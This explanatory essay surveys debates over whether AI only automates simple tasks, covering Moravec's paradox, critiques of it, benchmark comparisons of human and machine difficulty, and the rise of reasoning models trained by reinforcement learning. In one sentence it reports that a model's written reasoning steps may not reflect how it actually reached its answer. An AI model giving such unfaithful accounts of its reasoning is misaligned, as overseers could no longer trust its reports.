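# Automating simple tasks and automating thinking: how far AI has come and how researchers judge the gap

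## What is the claim that machines do simple things but cannot think?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what people do with their minds. In the 2010s its fastest-moving branch was machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Computers became able to recognise faces in photographs, transcribe speech and translate web pages well enough for everyday use. Many leading researchers, including some who had made these advances, warned the public not to overestimate them. They argued that machines had mastered comparatively simple activities but were still a long way from reasoning.

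In late 2026 AI systems prove major theorems, but they still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. The warning of the 2010s is therefore still accurate in some respects but not in others. It combined several claims that can be true or false independently, so each needs to be judged separately.

### How the systems of the 2010s worked

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. It repeats this through many layers until it produces an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a person. "Deep learning" refers to work with networks of many layers.

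The weights start out random and are set by training, not by hand. If A is the input, B is the right answer and w is all the weights together, the network is a function f(A; w), and training searches for a w that brings f(A; w) close to B across a large set of examples. For each example, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, usually a label supplied by a person, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It may repeat this step many millions of times.

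Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain team and was then running AI at the Chinese company Baidu, used the same letters in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), calling this type of AI "A→B". He wrote that almost all recent progress was of this type, and that its great weakness was how much data it needed. A program that tags photographs that contain people needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. Speech recognition needed tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

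A trained network is useful only if it generalises, meaning it performs well on cases that differ from its training data. Researchers usually check this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing systems. A high score on a benchmark of photographs shows a narrow capability, which is skill at one task or a small family of tasks and doesn't imply ability at others. A general capability is the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not prepared for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ.

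The systems that now dominate the field are language models, neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions. The first stage needs no hand-written labels because the text already contains the next word. Michael Jordan, in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), places these models in the machine-learning tradition because developers still gradually adjust the weights of a large predictive system, but now use massive quantities of human language. Most of the arguments that follow were made before such models became widely used consumer products.

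### Four versions of the claim

Ng offered a rule of thumb to business executives who wanted to know what they could automate. If an ordinary person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it, either now or soon. His examples were watching security video for suspicious behaviour, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

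Ng's rule covers only quick tasks. He did not write that slower tasks were out of reach, and a slow task may turn out to be a series of quick ones. He allowed that a breakthrough in higher forms of intelligence might well come, but he saw "no clear path yet". The rule also treats human effort as a measure of difficulty for machines, which fits poorly with Moravec's paradox, the observation that adult reasoning tests are easier for machines than the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

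Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, was more combative. In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, published in a journal in 2019, he wrote that the recent advances had come from low-level pattern recognition and movement control rather than high-level reasoning. He wanted less hype and a proper engineering discipline, modeled on chemical or electrical engineering, for the large systems of data and decisions people were already building.

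Jordan put it more bluntly in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a recorded conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. He called the game-playing programs of the company DeepMind "a parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath, built on known algorithms, massive hardware and a huge search through possible games. He said DeepMind's work on predicting how proteins fold was a real contribution to knowledge, but he refused to call it AI. He saw it as optimisation and biological knowledge, put together by good engineers.

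Hanson had answered the original essay with a rebuttal whose title began "AI: Nope, the revolution is here". In the conversation, he described a poster that Google researchers had presented at a conference around 2017, about a system that he said translated astonishingly well. When he asked how it dealt with syntax, they told him they didn't know much about that and weren't really working with a linguist. Hanson found this frightening, and Jordan predicted that such work would not get far in the real world. "But it has!" Hanson replied, adding that people were already using it. He argued more broadly that these networks had emergent properties, which nobody could predict from the statistics of the data.

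This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the networks as mere pattern-finders, since finding patterns had turned out to be enough for a task that seemed to need grammar. It is a weaker reply to the view that thinking was far off, which Hanson more or less shared. He told Jordan that nobody was going to find "the 70 trillion weight thing that all of sudden becomes intelligent", and he thought a new backlash against neural networks was quite possible.

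In 2018, Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared machines with animals. Eagles see better than any laboratory vision system, cats navigate better than self-driving cars, and dogs react to speech. None of them reasons as people do, so Darwiche saw no need to credit a machine with human-level intelligence for matching such skills. Colleagues objected that no animal plays Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a champion in 2016. He replied that a calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic without being intelligent, and that AlphaGo was in any case a hybrid of neural networks and decades-old search techniques.

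The comparison with animals rests on a technical distinction between fitting a function and having a model. Suppose that blowing air into a balloon raises a lever resting on top of it. From enough measurements, a network can learn to predict the lever's height from the amount of air, but the measurements don't show what happens if somebody pinches the balloon. Predicting that requires some representation of how the parts work together. Darwiche left open, however, whether much larger functions might one day approximate higher thinking well enough.

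Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, gave the most exact version of this claim in his lecture *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2019. He borrowed the two labels from psychology. System 1 is fast, intuitive, unconscious judgement, such as recognising a friend's face. System 2 is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thought, such as doing long division or planning a journey. On his slide, Bengio wrote "Current DL" (deep learning) under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2.

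Another of Bengio's slides read "Still far from human-level AI!", and he listed reasons. He said networks needed too many examples and too many human labels, and they made "stupid errors". Above all, they coped badly with situations unlike their training data. A person trapped in a car can think of smashing the window with a headrest without having seen it done, by recombining familiar ideas. Deep learning, he noted, was not very successful at this. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) gives an example of this weakness from the same year. Networks trained on school-style mathematics problems could add and subtract larger numbers than any in their training data, but they failed completely when asked to add more numbers at once than they had seen in training. This is consistent with the networks adding all the numbers in parallel instead of keeping a running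 subtotal.

Bengio thought deep learning could go further. In the lecture's abstract, he wrote that new tools were "opening the door" to System 2 tasks, and he singled out attention, a mechanism by which a network concentrates its computation on a few elements at a time. He doubted that larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough, so he proposed new kinds of network. He did not want to return to programs made of hand-written logical rules.

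### Three claims, and what would count against each

These four researchers agreed about a good deal, but the popular summary of their position (machines do simple things and cannot think) runs together three different claims:

- What machines do now is simple.
- Thinking machines are far off.
- Success at simple things is no evidence about thinking.

A person can hold any one of these views without the others. For example, someone in 2016 might have thought that the systems of that time were simple but that thinking machines were five years away.

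The claim that machines do only simple things describes the present, and one good counterexample would refute it. The counterexample has to be a task that people classed as "thinking" before a machine did it, and the machine has to succeed on problems it did not meet in training. Otherwise people can redefine "simple" as whatever a machine has managed, and no result could ever count against the claim. Jordan's remark on protein folding shows how easily this happens. He granted that the problem was very hard and the work valuable, but then classed the achievement as optimisation. Bengio's slide is valuable here because it put reasoning and planning on the "thinking" side in writing, in 2019.

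That year the best evidence supported the critics. The trained network in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* got 14 of 40 questions right on mathematics exams for British 16-year-olds, about an E grade, even with all questions involving figures left out. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the most famous problem in mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct. The claim that machines do only simple things no longer describes current systems, whatever one makes of the other two claims.

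The claim that thinking machines are far off is a forecast, so a result counts against it only by arriving earlier than predicted. Checking this requires a forecast that named both a task and a date, and few did. Shaw (2019) came close in *Language as a litmus test for AI*. Writing about the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz and her research on dialogue, he judged that systems able to take part in everyday human conversation were "probably decades hence". Fluent written conversation arrived within a few years. But Grosz's problem also included tone of voice and the way a speaker breaks off to scold a child, so the forecast looks too slow but has not been clearly refuted.

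Whether the claim holds also depends largely on what "thinking" has to include. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set a very high standard in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a 2019 list of published arguments. It defines human-level AI as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Proving a theorem, even a famous one, does not meet that standard. A forecast made in 2019 that machines were decades away from meeting it could therefore still be right, even though the same forecast about mathematical reasoning has turned out to be wrong.

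The claim about evidence is the most philosophical of the three and the hardest to test. Jordan made this claim when he told Hanson that winning at games might be a sign of interesting things to come, but that nobody could argue from that to the secrets of intelligence or a cure for cancer. Critics make a similar point when they describe the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating any early success as progress along a continuous path to general intelligence.

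This claim would be weaker if the same methods, given more data and computation but no fundamentally new idea, had carried systems from recognition to reasoning. The early successes would then have been evidence of progress toward reasoning, and people would have misjudged them. The claim would also be weaker if scores on narrow tasks reliably predicted skill on unrelated ones. The arrival of reasoning machines would not refute it by itself, because they might have come by a different route, in which case the photo taggers of 2016 were no guide. In 2019, Bengio was already leaning toward the view that the early successes mattered. He ended his lecture with the hypothesis that a machine needs good System 1 abilities to make System 2 efficient, which would make learning to see part of learning to reason.

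### Two gaps

Critics in the 2010s often pointed to abilities that researchers could describe but not build. AI Impacts collected the usual examples. One was the ability to build causal models, which the network with the balloon lacks. Another was compositionality, the ability to form new meanings from known parts, which lets anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" understand "the cat chased the dog". The list also included common sense and transferring what was learned on one task to another.

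"Describe" is meant in a fairly weak sense here. Researchers could say what a system with common sense would do and write test questions for it, but they could not say what would have to happen inside it. AI Impacts also noted, without taking a side, that one can resist the arguments it had gathered by denying either that human-level intelligence requires a given capacity or that current methods are unable to produce it.

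A second gap, between what researchers have built and what they can explain, was already wide in the years of photo taggers. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, illustrated it with handwritten digits in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), also a conversation with Hanson. The full explanation of how a network recognises a 2 is that it has a great many weights and the numbers pass through some functions to produce the answer, which is true but unsatisfying. Hinton said people can't explain it any better. Most will confidently describe how they recognise a 2, and he can then find a 2 that doesn't fit their description. We trust people to read digits because they keep getting them right, and he thought we should come to trust networks in the same way.

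It is not fully clear why the method works. Statisticians traditionally expected a model with far more adjustable numbers, or weights, than data to fit the accidents of its examples and fail on new ones. Yet Hinton had trained a network with about half a billion weights on a standard set of only 60,000 digit images, and it worked. Even a network large enough to memorise completely random labels will find the structure in real ones and generalise well. Hinton's partial explanation was that training more or less stops once the network makes no errors on its examples, but he said it would be very nice to really understand it.

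Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Hanson complained to Jordan that nobody knew how the networks worked. Jordan was less troubled, because nearest-neighbour matching, one of the oldest and simplest methods in statistics, also picks up patterns that no one understands when it is given enough data. He cared more about how such systems behave when they are used among people with their own interests. That priority is reasonable for an engineer, but less satisfactory for anyone who wants to predict what a network will do in an untested situation, where past successes are the only guide and may be a poor one.

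An ability can move from the first gap to the second, as fluent language did. In 2019 researchers could describe it but not build it. Now they have built it, but can explain only in part how the weights produce a given sentence. Something similar can happen with what the machines produce. Williams reports that Alpöge published no ordinary paper in English, only 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the result as unreadable to humans. Unlike the weights of a network, every step of that proof is open to inspection, but there are too many steps for a person to follow. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not yet have an account of why.

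## Are tasks that people find easy really the hardest for machines?

Ng's one-second rule implied that machines would soon do most things that people do with little thought. Almost thirty years earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University had concluded nearly the opposite. He wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

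Moravec described the experience behind this observation in *The Universal Robot* (1991). By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their machines. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained in 1991. Two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, while a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complicated and unreliable.

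Marvin Minsky, who worked on one of the block-building robots at MIT, tried to quantify the difference. He wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that a 1961 program that earned an A on an MIT calculus exam contained only about 100 facts, while a program from around 1970 that stacked and rearranged toy blocks needed about 1,000, and more ways of combining them. In the section *Easy Things Are Hard* of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he gave an example of what the extra knowledge was for. A child building a tower knows not to take the next block from the tower itself, but the robot's programmers had to deal with that problem explicitly. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

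Herbert Simon, who had co-written one of the first theorem-proving programs, took the opposite view. "Everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", he said, explaining that this was the time it takes to recognise your mother. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the remark as typical of early AI, which mostly studied reasoning about scenes already described in symbols. If Simon was right, researchers could leave perception for later, but the robots at MIT and Stanford got stuck on perception.

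### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec's explanation for the paradox has three premises:

1. Natural selection keeps improving useful skills, so the oldest skills are the best optimised. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
2. Well-optimised skills run without conscious attention, and nearly everyone has them, so they feel effortless.
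3. The better optimised a skill is, the more an engineer has to do to match it.

It follows that effortless skills should be hard to reproduce, but not that skills requiring effort are easy to reproduce, since a task can be hard for both people and machines. Moravec also believed that abstract thought is not intrinsically difficult and only seems so when people do it, but that is a further claim. The popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, treats the two claims as one.

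Each premise has a weak spot. Time alone does not optimise a skill if doing it better brings no advantage. Performing a skill without effort does not reliably show that the skill is old, since fluent adults read without trying and writing is only about five thousand years old. The premise about engineers is the most doubtful because it assumes that they have to work out how the skill is done, which is unnecessary if a machine can learn it from examples.

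### The argument from computing power

Moravec also had a quantitative argument. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the few parts of the nervous system that people understand well enough to compare with a computer program. It sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to compute one such signal. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec multiplied these figures:

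100 instructions × 1,000,000 signals × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it would take about 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. His 1991 estimate was ten times lower, which shows how rough these estimates are.

On this account, people see well because an enormous amount of well-organised brain circuitry handles vision, and they calculate badly because almost none of their circuitry suits arithmetic. William Shanks spent years in the nineteenth century computing 707 digits of pi by hand, but those after the 527th were wrong. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times weaker at perception and movement.

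He pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory were the lowlands, theorem proving and chess the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction the peaks. In 1998 he thought the water would cover the peaks within another half century.

In a comment on the essay that year, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, where progress had followed the speed of computers. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason. They worked on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and Moravec had not shown that faster machines would help with those problems.

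Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. He expected computers of brain-like power to be cheap by the 2020s. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, similar to a single H100, a chip made for AI work. That makes the remaining differences between people and machines harder to explain by computing power. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, pointed out that leading AI systems already used more computation than a brain does in a lifetime of learning, and far more data. He argued that they would be superhuman if their learning methods were as good as the brain's. He concluded that the brain must have better algorithms, at least for some tasks, and used evolution to guess which ones.

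### Which jobs should be hard to automate?

Erdil began with the genome, which he estimated holds only about 400 megabytes of information. Recording the brain's 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take about 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have encoded the strengths of those connections in our genes. It could only shape the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and the rest has to come from experience.

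People evolved a good learning system for some skills and a mediocre one for others. Erdil argued that a skill can be highly optimised only if it is old and being better at it greatly improved survival and reproduction. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but there was little selection pressure to improve it, because being good at it is of little use among animals that are bad at it. The general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new to have been highly optimised.

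Nobody can measure past selection pressure directly, so Erdil proposed using the variation between people as a proxy, since strong selection leaves people much alike. Nobody's metabolism is ten times more efficient than their neighbour's, for example, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People also tend to call a skill easy when everyone is about equally good at it, which would explain why the paradox surprises them. Erdil's rule is that the larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the earlier AI should automate the task.

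He expected four kinds of work to be at least partly automated early: the abstract side of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (novels, music, digital images), and substantial parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He based this division on dexterity rather than on whether the job is done in person, so he did not count teachers and pharmacists among the protected. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) turned similar ideas into a measure for the US labour market with four components: variance between workers, the amount of available data, how much of the job rests on knowledge people can't put into words, and how far the brain's algorithms surpass those of neural networks.

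Erdil called his picture speculative. The mathematical results of 2026 fit it, but they are weak evidence for the evolutionary part, because mathematics also has the unrelated advantage that computers can check proofs. Management would be a better test. People vary enormously in how well they manage, so by the proxy it should be automated early, but there is little data to learn from and no quick way to tell a good decision from a bad one. Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them, partly because of the lack of data. If he is right, a lack of data can matter more than a skill's evolutionary history.

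### How Ng's rule and the paradox can both be right

Ng's candidates for automation included judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, which by Moravec's reasoning is among the hardest tasks for a machine. Mitchell sided with Moravec and wrote that Ng had vastly underestimated the complexity of unconscious perception. That seems unfair to Ng, because his rule requires only that a network can learn perception from examples, not that perception is simple.

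Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining the cats in a photograph only in the 2010s. For most of that time programmers tried to write down rules for seeing, and they failed because people's knowledge of how to see is unconscious. Around 2012 deep learning, which learns from examples instead, sharply improved object recognition. The basic ideas were decades old, but researchers now had fast graphics chips and huge collections of images from the web. In 1991 Moravec had listed neural networks among the previous decade's well-publicised fads, but by 1998 he was describing how programs that learn had overtaken hand-built ones at reading printed text.

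Some tasks were easier to automate because people find them easy. Anyone can say in a second whether a photograph contains a cat, so a company can pay people to label a million photographs. It can also pay people to transcribe speech. Walking and tying a shoelace are harder to label because a person can't report the commands that the brain sends to the muscles. Labelled data therefore made it possible to automate some effortless skills but helped much less with others, and Ng's examples all came from the first group.

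Machines also acquired skills in a less tidy order than Moravec's landscape suggests. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a computer that was slow even for its time. That fits with Moravec putting theorem proving in the foothills. But good object recognition came around 2012, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only in 2026. "Theorem proving" covers both proofs, so it can't have a single height on the map.

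### Narayanan's critique

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in January 2026 that the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he pointed out that nobody had tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. Choosing the sample is difficult because researchers notice only some kinds of task.

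Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers automate these tasks every day, and researchers rarely write papers about them. Other tasks are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers make so little progress on these that they seldom discuss them. That leaves tasks like football, which people can do and machines can't yet, and tasks like searching the web, which machines do far better. These are the tasks that attract attention and money, and they fit the paradox.

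A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 of each kind. Human difficulty then gives no information about machine difficulty, so the correlation between them is zero, on a scale from −1 (the two ratings always disagree) to +1 (they always agree). Now suppose researchers pay attention to only 10 of the tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, and only 10 that are hard for both.

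| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 10 (of 100) | 100 (of 100) |
| **Hard for people** | 100 (of 100) | 10 (of 100) |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Every total here is 110, so the result is (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) = −9,900 / 12,100, or about −0.82. Anyone who saw only these 220 tasks would think that, as a general rule, tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines.

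Before the paradox had a name, Newell (1983), a longtime collaborator of Simon's, called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and recognition hard. He traced the myth to a split in the field between 1955 and 1965, when two groups of researchers each chose tasks that suited their tools. Engineers who worked with continuous quantities took up pattern recognition, while the people who called their work AI wrote programs that manipulated symbols and took up games and theorems.

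Narayanan also doubted the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS from the 1970s, which planned how to stack blocks by applying explicit rules. Such programs work in closed domains, where someone can specify all the rules in advance. They fail in the real world, where reasoning needs common sense, which is supposed to be one of the hard things for machines. Reasoning may have evolved recently and still depend on everything animal brains learned before it. If so, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire easily.

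He thought the paradox had done harm by encouraging people to expect superhuman reasoning in science or government soon, because machines had won at chess. It also encouraged them to be complacent about robots, though a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in computer vision. He advised people to stop trying to predict capabilities and to prepare for technologies that already exist, since even important inventions spread slowly. Electric power, for example, took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

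The selection argument counts against the popular version of the paradox, but it doesn't prove that the true correlation is zero, because the even split in the example is an assumption and nobody knows how to count "all tasks". The argument also mostly doesn't apply to Moravec's original remark. He was comparing two particular groups of skills as they stood in 1988, and he was right about those.

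### What happens when researchers measure it

In 2026, several groups partly tested whether the tasks people find easy are the hardest for machines. The clearest test is *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), which used 100 puzzles of several kinds, including arithmetic, mazes and Sudoku. It measured difficulty for people by how long they took to answer correctly, and for models by how much intermediate text they wrote before giving a valid answer. Within each kind of puzzle, those that were harder for people were generally harder for models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people.

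That looks like Moravec's paradox, but the negative sign comes largely from having arithmetic and mazes in the same set. Other sets give the opposite result. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave models six tests designed for children and found that difficulty for models rose with difficulty for people, although the models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mentally rotating shapes. In *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark about understanding other people's minds, models did well on most of the tasks where two human experts agreed on the answers, but they scored below 30% on tasks about perception, where the experts agreed every time.

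*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, on realistic computer work. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, compared with 44% of those under half an hour, so tasks that take people longer were more often hard for agents too. But only 11% of the short tasks were easy for the agents, because even these required them to read a screen and respond to what it showed.

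A positive correlation between what people and models find difficult can still mislead. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), which tested physical reasoning about videos, found a correlation of 0.38. On the clips that most people got wrong, a model called V-JEPA2 scored 50% and people scored 31%. The model was close to guessing on those clips, and it outscored people only because they did worse than chance.

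These results all come from benchmarks, whose designers rarely choose tasks that everyone finds trivial or impossible, so Narayanan's complaint still partly applies. But the results are enough to reject the idea that human and machine difficulty are simply opposites. A harder puzzle of the same kind is usually harder for both people and machines. Comparisons between different kinds of task, which people usually want to make, are much less reliable.

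### Is reasoning easy only in closed domains?

Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". Ten months later, an AI model and a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which counts against part of what he said. He had described the older, symbolic kind of reasoning as working only in closed, extremely narrow domains like chess. Mathematics is a field of research, and it is broad, because a proof can draw on any branch of the subject and nobody can list the useful ideas in advance.

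But mathematics is closed in the way that mattered most to his argument, because its rules for a valid step are complete and a computer can apply them. Narayanan suggested that the lack of such checks may be what limits reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from each result, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which were good. He added that medical reasoning, whether by doctors or machines, can't go far beyond what medicine knows. The mathematical results are what we would expect if he was right about checking, but they are not evidence about law or medicine. The poor scores in *OSWorld 2.0* don't settle the question either, because much of the difficulty was in perceiving and operating a screen.

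So a weaker version of his claim still holds. Machines can now reason at the research level where the rules are closed, even when the subject is vast. Their success in mathematics doesn't show whether they can do the same where nobody can check the answer quickly.

### Better predictors than human effort

Two properties of a task predict its difficulty for machines better than the effort it takes a person. The first is how many examples exist of the task done well, in a form that a network can learn from. This explains why machines could recognise objects before they could do plumbing, though most adults find neither mysterious. The second is whether results can be checked automatically, which lets a system practise without a person marking each attempt. Software can check a mathematical proof but not a legal brief, although both take years of training to write.

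The third is whether the rules are closed or open. Chess is closed because its rules cover every position that can arise. Moravec pointed out in 1991 that a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The program could do well on cases its rules covered, but it had no way to detect when they no longer applied.

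These properties often occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes, and people identified them partly by looking back at what had worked. Their practical advantage over human effort and evolutionary age is that people can change them. A company can collect more examples, and programmers can build a checker where none existed. Proof-checking software, for example, gave machines automatic feedback on whether a proof was correct, although it did not make hard theorems any easier for an unaided mathematician.

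## How did machines come to reason in many steps?

Automatic checking would not have helped the networks of 2019 much, because they had no good way to work through a problem in steps. Language models overcame this weakness by writing out each step, and developers then trained them to do it well.

### Written steps as working memory

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each new token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. In every layer it uses attention, the mechanism Bengio singled out in his lecture, to collect information from earlier tokens. The number of layers does not grow when the problem gets harder, which limits how many operations the network can do one after another before it produces a token.

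A model that has to answer 47 × 86 immediately must do the whole multiplication in one pass through its layers. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, both results become part of its input, and it only has to add them: 3,760 + 282 = 4,042. The text serves as memory, as paper does for a person, and each token the model writes gives it another pass through all the layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that, under standard assumptions, an idealised transformer that answers at once cannot solve even some simple problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. If it can first write a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the length of the input, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist,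 but training might never find them.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had already shown in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that written steps help in practice. They gave a model with 540 billion weights eight sample problems with written-out solutions before each question. Its score on school word problems rose from 18% to 57% without further training. Human text is full of worked solutions, and the model had evidently learned something from them that it didn't use when it had to answer immediately.

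But mistakes add up over a long chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step argument without error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. Reasoning over hundreds of steps therefore required models that made far fewer mistakes or could detect and correct them.

### Training on checked answers

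OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI published little about its training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

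The method is reinforcement learning, which means training by reward instead of by showing the network the right output. It works on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check automatically and reliably:

1. The model writes several separate attempts at the same problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It shifts the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely, and those in worse ones less likely.

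If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. (DeepSeek also divides these differences by their standard deviation.) If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

DeepSeek applied this to a model without first giving it extra training on worked solutions, and its score on the same examination rose from 16% to 71%. During training the model began to write longer chains, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, though no one had programmed it to. Its text was also hard to read and switched between languages, which is unsurprising because nearly all of the reward depended on the final answer. DeepSeek added readable examples before training the version it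 released as its main product.

When a model is rewarded for its final answer, flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning. The written steps also may not reflect how the model really reached its answer. Researchers also disagree about how much the training adds. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the original models, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. This suggests that training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already reach. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that much longer training produced solutions the original model never found. Both findings can be right, since they concern different amounts of training.

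### More attempts, tools and teams

Once a model can reason, developers can also use more computation on each problem. The simplest way is to let the model think for longer, and another is to run many attempts in parallel. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. This is useful only if a person or a program can recognise the successful attempt. For numerical answers, choosing the most common one often works, and doing so with 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74% to 83%. This method doesn't work for proofs, because no two attempts will be alike.

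Proof checkers fill that gap. Lean, the best known, is a programming language in which every step of a proof has to follow from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. That statement may be only a page long, even when the proof runs to thousands of pages. Agents can also search the literature, run code to test a guess, and split up the work among themselves.

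AI progressed very quickly in competition mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit of four and a half hours.

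Research results followed within a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). That summer another OpenAI model, Astra, solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as saying that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then worked with the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

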